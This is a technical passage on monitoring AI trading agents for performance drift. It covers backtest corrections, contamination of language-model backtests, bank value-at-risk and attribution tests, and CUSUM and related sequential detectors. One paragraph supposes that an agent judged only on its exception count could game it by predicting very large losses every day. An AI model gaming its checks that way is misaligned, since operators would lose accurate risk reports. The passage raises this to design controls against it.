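Here v is the variance of the true Sharpe ratios among the candidate strategies, and s² is the variance of the measurement error. If the true ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the backtest covers one year, the fraction is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. A backtested ratio of 3.0 then becomes 0.6. This method requires an assumption about how good the candidates usually are, but not the number of trials. As a rough check, an extra percentage point of return in the year before launch was associated with only 0.14 extra points in the year after in Liu's data.

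Liu also proposes lowering the expected return by 5 percentage points for every standard deviation the strategy's type had outperformed its long-run average. In his worked example, a backtested return of 12% becomes an expected loss of nearly 6%. That adjustment looks too large. In a normal distribution, the averages of the best and worst fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, and the results of those two groups in the study differed by roughly 5 points. That suggests an adjustment of about 2 points per standard deviation, which would turn the 12% into a loss of just over 1%.

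It also helps to rerun the backtest software on the live period, using the agent's stored decisions. Suppose the original backtest predicted a return of 12% a year, the rerun shows 7% and the account earned 4%. The 3 points between the rerun and the account come from fills, market impact and software errors. The 5 points between the original backtest and the rerun come from selection, luck or a change in the market. The rerun has to use stored decisions because a language model may choose different trades when given the same data again.

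An operator could also estimate the baseline from a trial period with small amounts of money. The trial captures real fills but little of the market impact of larger orders, and a few months is too short to measure the average return well. If the strategy is already failing during the trial, the baseline will include that failure and the monitor will not flag it. The operator should therefore finalize the corrected baseline before launch and keep the original backtest on record, so that later readers can tell whether the strategy got worse or was never good.

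### Language models that have seen the test period

Backtests of agents built on language models can also mislead when the model's training data cover the test period. Suppose someone tests an agent on data from 2023 with a model whose training data run to 2025. The training data may include reports that several American banks failed in March 2023 and that Nvidia's shares soared. Even if the model can't reproduce any prices, general information about which companies prospered is enough to improve the agent's choices in the backtest. The agent won't have that advantage in live trading.

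Telling the model to ignore everything after 2023 does not remove that information from its weights. Hiding company names and dates may help, but a model can sometimes recognise a company from its accounts or a description of its products. The safest test uses only data from after the model's training ended. That period is short for any new model, and switching to a newer model usually shortens it again. With four months of data, the standard deviation of a measured annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.7, so even a good strategy can easily appear to lose money.

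People can introduce the same kind of hindsight. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) tested a stock-ranking model on up to 100 American companies with exposure to AI. The simulated portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.73 from 2016 to 2025, and its deflated Sharpe ratio, calculated for five trials, was above 0.999. But Sanderink compiled the list of companies knowing which AI themes had later done well, and warns that this may have inflated the results. The deflated Sharpe ratio does not correct for this because the choice of companies was not counted as a trial.

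Several benchmarks use recent or live market data to try to avoid contamination. *StockBench* (2025) replayed market data from March to June 2025 instead of trading live, and most of the language-model agents it tested struggled to beat buying and holding the same shares. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on live data from American stocks and the prediction market Polymarket. Models that ranked highly in users' votes on general chatbot quality did not necessarily trade better. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models on American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and found that most had poor returns and weak risk management.

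These results are a good reason to distrust impressive backtests, but they are weak evidence about which model trades best. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from 50 days of returns has a standard error of more than 2, so chance alone could reorder much of a ranking. All three benchmarks also predate the current generation of models. More importantly for monitoring, they compare models with each other or with the market, which doesn't measure contamination. Measuring it would require running the same agent on periods before and after its training ended, and allowing for differences in market conditions between them.

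### Changes in inputs and changes in their meaning

Even with a good baseline, the monitor has to wait for outcomes. If an agent predicts returns over the next 20 trading days, nobody can fully check today's prediction for about a month. It would be very useful to detect drift using only the agent's inputs.

Whether a monitor can detect a change before the outcomes of trades are known depends on what has changed. Suppose an agent buys shares in companies that report higher profits than analysts expected. If such reports become rarer or share prices become more volatile, the agent's inputs have changed, and a monitor can detect that immediately. But if investors stop bidding up shares after good reports, the reports may look the same as before. The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and a monitor can detect that only from the outcomes.

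Sanderink expresses this as a bound on any detector that uses only scores calculated from the inputs:

best balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the detector correctly recognises the old conditions and how often it correctly recognises the new ones. δ measures how far the distribution of inputs has moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. No such detector can exceed a balanced accuracy of 60% if δ is 0.2, or 50%, the same as chance, if δ is 0.

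The proof combines two standard results. The best possible test for telling two distributions apart has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + δ), and calculating a score from the inputs cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. The bound therefore covers an agent's stated confidence and the disagreement between several models, as long as both depend only on the inputs. It also applies to asking a language model whether its strategy still works, unless the prompt includes recent results. Sanderink acknowledges that researchers already knew the basic limit, and presents its application to stock rankings as new.

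Two tests on images illustrate the bound. Sanderink used a standard set of 10,000 photographs with 19 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity, making 95 batches. A second model estimated how wrong an image classifier would be on each photograph, and Sanderink averaged these estimates over each batch. The averages had an AUC of 0.955 for identifying the batches on which the classifier did badly. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

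Sanderink then kept the original photographs and shuffled their correct labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's errors varied enormously, but the inputs and the estimated errors stayed the same, and the AUC was exactly 0.500. This result was guaranteed because the second model never receives the labels, so the experiment demonstrates the bound but is not independent evidence for it.

### Using partial outcomes

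The stock test is more informative because real markets rarely change in only one way. Sanderink's model ranked the AI-related shares by their expected return over the next 20 trading days, and a second model estimated the error in each rank. The average of these estimates across all the shares identified days with bad rankings at an AUC of about 0.55 over 1,865 days. In the final 84 days the AUC was 0.750, probably because the inputs changed at the same time. Scores calculated from inputs can therefore help in some periods, but an operator cannot know in advance which ones.

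Sanderink had better results with partial outcomes. After five of the 20 days, the monitor compares the predicted ranking with returns so far. It smooths these comparisons and adds any shortfalls to a running total, called a CUSUM, raising an alarm when the total grows too large. It detected breakdowns in the model's rankings with an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for a monitor that waited for the full 20 days.

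The 0.55 and 0.796 scores are not directly comparable, because one is for bad days and the other is for lasting breakdowns. On breakdowns that were not preceded by a change in inputs, the partial-outcome test scored 0.760 and a monitor of input changes scored 0.393. That comparison is partly circular, because Sanderink used the same input monitor to decide which breakdowns belonged in the group. The comparison with the slower monitor avoids this problem. With the same allowance for false alarms, the partial-outcome test caught 10 of 21 such breakdowns, which is less than half, and the slower monitor caught 5. When both caught the same breakdown, the partial-outcome test typically caught it 25 trading days earlier.

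Detecting bad rankings did not make the strategy more profitable. Sanderink simulated a rule that stopped trading when recent full outcomes were poor, combined with limits on the riskiest positions. The Sharpe ratio fell from 2.73 to 1.88, while the largest drawdown during a difficult period in 2024 shrank only from 7.4% to 6.7%. The portfolio had often made money even when its overall ranking was poor, so stopping gave up those gains.

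All of this evidence comes from one author, one hand-picked group of stocks and a historical simulation. The ranking model also failed its acceptance test in the final period, and Sanderink designed the method after seeing the kind of failure it was meant to catch. During a few weeks of monitoring in 2026, an alarm for changed inputs went off on 13 March, and the rankings were badly wrong in early April, after an American tariff announcement. One episode is not enough to tell whether the alarm was a warning or a coincidence. The mathematical bound does not depend on any of these results, but the value of partial outcomes needs testing on other markets.

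The method is easy to try because it requires only the original prediction and the price five days later. Its baseline should come from past results at the same stage, because a poor result on day five may be normal for a strategy that usually makes most of its profit in the last ten days.

### Early warnings from trading behaviour

A monitor could also look for changes in how an agent trades, such as larger bets or missing stop-loss orders. In copy trading, followers automatically repeat a chosen trader's trades, so they share that trader's losses. Many services offer risk scores on the assumption that a trader's behaviour deteriorates before the account collapses. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (Peng, 2026) tested this assumption on Hyperliquid, where trading records are public.

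Peng selected 10,395 accounts that had held at least $25,000 before June 2025 and followed them for eleven months. Peng counted an account as blown up if it fell by more than 70% from its peak without recovering within 30 days, and if trading losses caused at least half of the fall. The last condition was needed because 65% of the apparent collapses were withdrawals. In an earlier version of the study, Peng had counted withdrawals as blow-ups and reported a useful detector.

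Of 2,477 traders who blew up, only 216 (9%) showed visibly worse behaviour before their account had fallen by 10%, and 69% showed no behavioural signal. Where Peng could date both changes, behaviour typically worsened eight days after the account began to fall. Nearly all the early signals were increases in leverage, meaning larger positions relative to the trader's own money.

Peng then built a detector that combined measures of leverage, discipline and emotional trading. Peng fixed its settings before opening the test data, which covered 990 blow-ups and 404 stable accounts, and compared the detector with three simpler rules.

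| Warning rule | Blow-ups flagged early | Stable accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Leverage unusually high for that trader | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Losses accelerating | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Leverage rising while adding to a losing position | 15.3% | 17.1% |

The combined detector flagged a larger share of stable accounts than of accounts about to blow up, and its AUC was 0.49. Only the simple check for high leverage had a noticeable advantage, and it missed nine in ten blow-ups. Peng concludes that a plain limit on losses would work better. That is plausible for sudden collapses, but the study did not measure how much money such a limit would have saved.

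Peng pre-registered the study in a timestamped record of the project's own code, which is weaker than using an independent registry. The results also come from a single exchange, and Peng had to estimate leverage from public orders. An operator monitoring its own agent knows the agent's exact leverage, instructions and recorded predictions, and might detect trouble that Peng could not. Nobody has yet shown this in a comparable test, so for now changes in behaviour are better used to prompt an investigation than to replace limits based on actual losses.

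## Bank tests of predicted against actual profit and loss

Every day, a large bank predicts how much its traders could lose by the next day. If losses exceed the prediction too often, the bank has to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. This test has published thresholds and a fixed consequence for each result, and monitoring of trading agents mostly lacks both.

### Value at risk

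A portfolio's one-day value at risk is the amount its losses should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's 99% value at risk is $10 million, its model predicts a loss above $10 million on one day in a hundred. If daily profit and loss is normally distributed with a mean of zero, 99% value at risk is 2.33 times the standard deviation, so $10 million corresponds to a standard deviation of about $4.3 million.

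Value at risk does not show how large the losses beyond it could be. The latest international rules therefore base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days. They still use value at risk to test the model, because it is easy to check whether each day's loss exceeded it.

### Counting the days that exceed the prediction

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets standards for countries to adopt. Under the backtesting chapter of the committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its daily value at risk with its profit and loss over the last 250 trading days, about a year. Banks call this backtesting, although it checks a model's daily predictions rather than simulating a strategy.

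A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the prediction. It also counts if the bank can't calculate one of the two numbers, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. An operator could usefully apply the same rule to an agent that trades without recording a prediction.

The bank compares its predictions with two versions of profit and loss. The actual version includes trades made during the day. The hypothetical version uses the day's prices to revalue the positions held at the previous close, as if nobody had traded since. Both exclude fees and commissions. The larger of the two exception counts decides the result.

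The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that a value-at-risk model assumes a fixed portfolio, so trading during the day can cause a loss above the prediction even if the model is sound. The actual results are still worth checking because they can reveal swings in profit and loss that a correctly calculated risk measure misses.

The exception count puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone (older versions of the rules call the middle zone yellow) and sets a multiplier used to calculate its capital requirement. According to the capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the requirement for desks that use internal models is broadly the multiplier times the average risk measure over the last 60 days, or the latest measure if that is higher. If the average is $40 million, the bank needs $60 million of capital in the green zone, $68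 million with five exceptions and $80 million in the red zone. A supervisor can forbid a bank in the red zone from using its model.

### How often the count is wrong

If a model is correct and exceptions are independent, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution:

probability of k exceptions = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The probabilities of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. If losses exceed the model's prediction on 2% of days, twice the correct rate, 0.02 and 0.98 replace 0.01 and 0.99. The model then stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time.

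The Committee's figures give the following probabilities for each zone:

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Correct model (1% of days) | 2% of days | 3% of days | 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off would keep both kinds of error low, so the Committee chose three zones. An amber result raises the capital requirement, but the bank can present other evidence about its model. A red result is so unlikely for a correct model that the multiplier rises automatically.

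The multipliers are meant to correct the prediction as well as penalise the bank. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's 99% prediction is actually a 98% prediction. Under a normal distribution, the 99% loss is 13% larger than the 98% loss, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceptions suggest a 96% prediction, which would need a 33% correction, matching the increase from 1.50 to 2.00. The Committee says that it also considered the possibility of more frequent extreme losses, but the multipliers match the normal distribution so closely that they include almost no extra margin for such losses.

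The rules are more lenient for individual trading desks, teams that trade one type of product. A bank can no longer use its model for a desk that has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% prediction on 5% of days still has about a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12, in which case the bank would lose the use of the model there only if the desk failed another test.

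### Clustered exceptions

The binomial figures assume that an exception on one day does not make another the next day more likely. However, volatile days tend to follow each other, so a model that reacts slowly to rising volatility often produces several exceptions close together.

Clustering can make a model with the right average number of exceptions look much worse. If exceptions always came in pairs but still averaged 2.5 a year, the probability of leaving the green zone would rise only from 10.8% to about 13%, but the probability of a red result would rise from about 0.03% to 0.9%. Clustering can also hide a dangerous fault. A bank with four exceptions on consecutive days stays in the green zone, even though it underestimated its risk on the days when accuracy mattered most.

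Paul Kupiec's test, published in 1995, checks only the number of exceptions. For x exceptions in T days, it compares the probability of the results under the promised rate of 1% with their probability under the observed rate, x ÷ T:

Kupiec statistic = −2 × ln{[0.99^(T − x) × 0.01^x] ÷ [(1 − x/T)^(T − x) × (x/T)^x]}

At the usual 5% significance level, a model fails if the statistic exceeds 3.84. Over 250 days, six exceptions give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so a model fails if it has seven or more. A model with no exceptions also fails, with a statistic of 5.03, because its predicted losses may be too large. The 5% level is only approximate for so few exceptions, and a correct model fails 9.5% of the time. A model with exceptions on 2% of days fails only 24% of the time.

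Peter Christoffersen added a test for clustering in 1998. It compares the share of ordinary days followed by an exception, a, with the share of exceptions followed by another exception, b. If exceptions are independent, both should be close to the overall share, c:

Christoffersen statistic = 2 × [ln L(a, b) − ln L(c, c)]

L(a, b) = (1 − a)^n₀₀ × a^n₀₁ × (1 − b)^n₁₀ × b^n₁₁

Here n₀₁ is the number of exceptions that followed an ordinary day, and n₁₁ is the number that followed another exception. Similarly, n₀₀ is the number of ordinary days that followed an ordinary day, and n₁₀ is the number that followed an exception. The cut-off is again 3.84. Adding the Kupiec statistic gives a joint test of the number and timing of exceptions, with a cut-off of 5.99.

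Four consecutive exceptions in the middle of a 250-day period have a Kupiec statistic of only 0.77 but a Christoffersen statistic of about 23. If no two of the four exceptions fall on consecutive days, the Christoffersen statistic drops to about 0.1. The Christoffersen test's main weakness is that it compares only neighbouring days, so it misses clusters such as exceptions on the Monday, Wednesday and Friday of the same week.

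None of these tests measures how far a loss exceeds the prediction. If the predicted loss is $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $100 million each count as one exception. The Basel rules require a bank to document and explain every exception, which gives its staff a chance to notice the difference.

### The profit and loss attribution test

Even a perfect pricing model would produce exceptions if the market moved unexpectedly. The profit and loss attribution test removes this source of error by giving the risk model the actual market movements and checking whether it reproduces the desk's results.

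The test compares two daily series over 250 days. One is the hypothetical profit and loss described above, calculated with the pricing models the desk uses for its reported results. The other is the risk-theoretical profit and loss, which comes from the bank's risk model and reflects only the market prices and rates in that model. Both use the same positions. If the risk model omits a price that affects the desk's profit and loss, or uses too crude a formula for an option, the series will differ.

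To calculate the Spearman rank correlation, the bank ranks the days from worst to best in each series and measures the correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the days rank in the same order in both series. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the two distributions, regardless of the order of the days. For every amount of profit or loss, the bank finds the share of days at or below that amount in each series, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

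| Zone | Rank correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | Keeps using its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Keeps using its model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | Must use the regulators' standard formula |

Each statistic detects errors that the other misses. If the risk model halves every gain and loss, the rank correlation is still 1. The largest difference between the distributions, however, is about 0.16 for normally distributed results, which is in the red zone. If the model predicts the right gains and losses but on the wrong days, the distributions match and the rank correlation is close to zero.

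A desk in the red zone moves to the standardised approach, a formula with risk weights set by regulators, which usually requires more capital. To use its model again, the desk needs a green attribution result and an acceptable exception count over the past 12 months. In the amber zone, the surcharge depends on how much more capital the standardised approach would have required than the desk's model.

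The Basel text gives p-values of 0.264 and 0.055 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics of 0.09 and 0.12. These match the standard formula for two independent samples of 250, but the predicted and actual series are not independent, because they cover the same days and positions. With a good risk model, differences this large should therefore occur much less often than 26.4% and 5.5% of the time, so the p-values are not the test's false-alarm rates.

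A desk can also breach the correlation limit by reducing its risk. Suppose that minor pricing differences between the two systems add random noise with a standard deviation of $100,000 a day. If the desk's profit and loss has a standard deviation of $1 million, the rank correlation will be above 0.99. If the desk then hedges its positions until the standard deviation of its profit and loss falls to $100,000, the same noise will lower the rank correlation to about 0.69, which is in the red zone.

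### Where the rules apply in 2026

The exception count dates from 1996 and is part of the older capital rules that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States still use. The attribution test is part of newer standards, which members of the Basel Committee agreed to introduce in 2022 but later postponed to 2023. Canada and Japan have introduced them.

The EU has postponed the new rules twice, and they are now due to apply from 1 January 2027. Its banks will have to calculate the attribution test, but under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), a failure will have no direct effect on capital until the end of 2029. The Commission justifies this by saying that several desks have struggled to pass even where the model may not have been at fault. It adds that other jurisdictions have also made the test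 a monitoring tool, at least temporarily. According to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the relief depends on the European Parliament and the Council not objecting.

In the UK, draft legislation would delay the new requirements for internal models until 1 January 2028 and let banks use their existing models through 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026). American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 that includes a revised market-risk rule, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026), but the European Commission notes that the proposal gave no clear starting date.

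Few banks have faced the consequences of the attribution test so far. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, October 2026) reported that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe. The test's official limits of 0.80 and 0.09 are a poor template for an automatic trigger, because there is little experience to show that they separate good models from bad ones.

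### American guidance on model risk

American regulators take a broader approach that covers models in general and sets no fixed thresholds. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators jointly published *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators define outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. If the analysis finds material errors or persistent deviations beyond the performance thresholds the bank has set, the model may need to be adjusted, recalibrated or redeveloped. Ongoing monitoring also covers changes in products, clients, data and market conditions that could make a model unsuitable. The regulators recommend outcomes analysis to evaluate expert judgment in models that depend heavily on it.

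This would suit a trading agent well, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models, as the press reported, because they are new and changing quickly. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for these systems under their own risk management. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) noted that the regulators had promised to ask soon for public input on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

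The exclusion may not cover everything an agent uses. The guidance still applies to traditional quantitative models, so a bank would probably have to treat a fitted square-root cost formula as a model even if a language-model agent used its predictions. The guidance would not cover the notes and prompts that determine what the agent buys.

Even within its scope, the guidance is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Basel rules are a much more useful source of specific tests, while SR 26-2 is a reasonable outline of the work that surrounds those tests.

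### Using the tests on an agent that changes within days

A bank's portfolio changes every day, but the exception count remains valid because each day's value at risk is calculated for that day's portfolio. An agent can likewise change its positions as often as it wants, but changing the world model behind its predictions causes a problem. If it rewrites that model every month, a 250-day count combines the results of about a dozen models, and good results from earlier models can hide a bad month with the latest one.

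Restarting the count with every new model leaves too little data. The Committee's rule for other sample sizes starts the amber zone at the smallest number of exceptions for which a correct model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many or fewer. For a 20-day sample, amber starts at one exception. A correct model would then fall outside the green zone 18% of the time, and a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions would stay in it 67% of the time.

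Counting exceptions by trade instead of by day helps if the agent makes a prediction for each trade. An agent making 200 trades a day would complete 1,000 in a five-day week. If those trades are independent, amber starts at 15 exceptions. A correct model would then leave green about 8% of the time, and a model with twice the proper exception rate would stay in green only about 10% of the time. Overlapping trades would make the count less reliable. The agent's predictions of daily profit would still produce only five results that week. Tests that update with every observation can make better use of such short records than a yearly count.

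Value at risk at the close also fails for an agent that sells everything before the end of the day. With no positions left, its predicted overnight loss and its hypothetical profit and loss are both zero, however much it loses during trading hours. Its actual loss would exceed the prediction on every losing day. The prediction should instead cover the whole trading session, including the positions the agent plans to take. The prediction should also include fees, which the Basel tests leave out, because an agent that trades often can lose money through fees alone.

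The attribution test separates model errors from market surprises, which is useful for any agent that values complex positions. The operator can put the actual market movements into the agent's valuation model and compare the result with the profit or loss in the account. But the test's correlation limit of 0.80 would make no sense for trading costs. If predicted costs have a standard deviation of 5 basis points across orders and price noise has a standard deviation of 80, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with the realised costs of individual orders.

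Banks also have a reason not to exaggerate their risk, because a higher risk measure requires more capital. An agent judged only on its exceptions could avoid them by predicting very large losses every day. Kupiec's test would eventually flag this, but a position limit based on predicted loss would discourage it from the start. If an agent may hold positions with a total predicted loss of up to $10,000, doubling the loss it predicts for each position halves the amount it can hold.

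The Basel multiplier could work the same way. After five exceptions in 250 comparable predictions, the operator could multiply the agent's predicted loss by 1.13, which would reduce its largest position by about 12%. The agent would keep trading while someone investigated the cause. This response is proportionate to weak evidence but far too slow for a program that could lose its whole account in an afternoon. Banks update their desk classifications quarterly, and a higher capital requirement does not stop a trade, so separate rules require a means to stop trading.

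The Committee also allows an exception for rare periods of extreme market stress, when accurate models at several banks may fail at once. Supervisors can let the affected desks keep using their models, provided they update them as quickly as practicable and still follow their normal procedures for changes. An operator with several agents could similarly check how many are failing to see whether the market has changed or one agent has gone wrong. This works only if the agents have different world models. Agents that use the same language model or cost formula could all fail because of the same mistake, even in a normal market.

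## Sequential tests for drift

A bank counts exceptions over a fixed number of days, but an operator can check a trading agent after every trade. Checking that often calls for a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks as new results arrive.

### Why an ordinary test eventually raises a false alarm

Suppose a monitor averages all the standardised gaps so far after each trade and multiplies the average by √n, where n is the number of trades so far. It raises an alarm if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the monitor checked only once, after a number of trades chosen in advance, this would be an ordinary significance test with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

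Each further check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the gaps are independent and normally distributed and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten trades, 37% after 100 and more than half after 1,000. It keeps rising towards 100% because the result will eventually cross any fixed limit.

A monitor that repeats an ordinary test after every trade makes the same mistake as a scientist who collects data until a result becomes significant. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, cited in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

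The test is also slow, because a long record of good predictions dilutes a recent change. If costs rise by one standard deviation after 1,000 normal trades, the expected test statistic takes another 64 trades to reach 1.96.

### Average run length and detection delay

Let N be the number of the trade at which the monitor raises its alarm, and let ν be the number of trades before the change. The two standard measures of a sequential test are:

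average run length = E∞[N]

detection delay = Eν[N − ν | N > ν]

E∞ is the mean if no change ever happens, and Eν is the mean if the change comes right after trade ν. The condition N > ν excludes cases where the monitor raised a false alarm before the change. For an agent that makes 200 trades a day, an average run length of 500 trades means a false alarm about every two and a half days.

The delay can depend on when the change happens, so statisticians usually look at the worst case. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) describes two versions. Moshe Pollak's is the largest average delay over all change times ν. Gary Lorden's is stricter because it also assumes the least favourable results before the change, such as a run of unusually cheap trades that leaves the monitor as far as possible from its threshold.

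### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 for factories. Its simplest form raises an alarm whenever a single standardised gap is above 3 or below −3. If the gaps are independent and the probability of an alarm on each trade is p, the average run length is 1 ÷ p. For normally distributed gaps, p is 0.27%, so false alarms occur about once every 370 trades on average. If the average gap rises by one standard deviation, p rises to 2.28% and the mean delay is 44 trades.

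The chart is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest trade. Ten consecutive gaps of 1.5 would be very unlikely by chance, but none of them would trigger an alarm. Factories often add rules to catch such patterns, such as an alarm after a long run of results on the same side of the average. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, these rules make false alarms much more frequent, and a chart that combines past results is a better choice.

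### The exponentially weighted average

One such chart uses an average that gives recent trades more weight:

w_t = λ × z_t + (1 − λ) × w_{t−1}

Here z_t is the latest standardised gap, w starts at zero, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.2, the last three trades have weights of 20%, 16% and 12.8%, starting with the latest. The monitor raises an alarm when w is further from zero than L × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ)), where L sets the width of the limits. With the same λ, an L of 2.938 puts the limits at ±0.98 and gives an average run length of 465.

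The best λ depends on the size of the change. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated delays for many values of λ, each with limits that gave an average run length of 500. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay was 29 trades with λ at 0.05 and 140 with λ at 0.75. For a shift of one standard deviation, the best values of λ were between 0.12 and 0.15. For a shift of three standard deviations, the delay was 3.5 trades with λ at 0.05 and 1.9 with λ at 0.75.

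Lucas and Saccucci also found that the time to a false alarm has a nearly geometric distribution, except for very short runs, so the chance of a false alarm is about the same on every trade. With an average run length of 500, about one monitor in ten would raise a false alarm within 52 trades, and half would within about 350.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the gaps instead of averaging them. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. To detect a rise in costs, the monitor calculates:

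S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

S starts at zero, and the monitor subtracts an allowance, k, on every trade. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. If nothing has changed, S falls by an average of 0.5 per trade and stays close to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, S rises by an average of 0.5 per trade, so it should reach a threshold of 5 in about ten trades.

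In this example, costs rise by one standard deviation after the sixth trade. The last column shows the exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.2.

| Trade | Standardised gap | CUSUM (k = 0.5) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
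| 8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 0.88 |
| 14 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.07 |

On the third trade, for instance, the total is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. On the fourth it would be −0.4, so the monitor resets it to zero. Both methods raise an alarm on trade 14, eight trades after the change. The largest single gap is 2.3, so a Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm.

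CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. The total was last at zero on trade 6, which suggests that the change began on trade 7. The estimated size is k plus the final total divided by the number of trades since trade 6, or 0.5 + 6.0 ÷ 8 = 1.25 standard deviations. This estimate tends to be too high when the alarm comes quickly, because a quick alarm usually requires some bad luck on top of the change.

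To detect a fall in costs as well, the monitor keeps a second total that subtracts each gap instead of adding it. A fall matters because an agent that overestimates its costs will reject profitable trades.

### How the methods compare

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the following average numbers of observations before an alarm, for charts that detect shifts in either direction:

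| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart, limits at ±3 | Weighted average, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The weighted average and CUSUM perform almost equally well. Both detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so factories often run it alongside CUSUM. However, the two together raise more false alarms than either alone.

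The head start sets both totals to h ÷ 2 instead of zero when monitoring begins. It would suit an agent that has just restarted with a new cost model, since the new model may also be wrong. The shorter detection delays apply only if the shift is already present at the start.

A formula by David Siegmund gives good approximations for other settings. For a CUSUM that detects shifts in one direction:

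average number of trades ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

Δ is the average standardised gap minus k, and b is h + 1.166. If k is 0.5, h is 5 and there has been no change, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives an average of 938 trades between false alarms. A monitor with two totals raises false alarms twice as often, about every 469 trades, which is close to the published figure of 465.

In the earlier example of an agent that makes 200 purchases a day, an alarm set at four standard deviations on single trades detected a cost increase of one standard deviation only after the agent had lost about $370,000. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8.5 has almost the same rate of false alarms but detects the increase in about 17 trades, after a loss of about $8,700.

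### The optimality of CUSUM

CUSUM continually compares two explanations for recent trades, one in which the gaps have changed and one in which they haven't. For each gap, the monitor calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the gap's probability density after the change divided by its density before the change. If the gaps are normally distributed and the change raises their average by δ standard deviations, the logarithm of this ratio is δ × (z − δ ÷ 2). k should therefore be half the shift, so that the CUSUM total equals the accumulated log likelihood ratio divided by δ.

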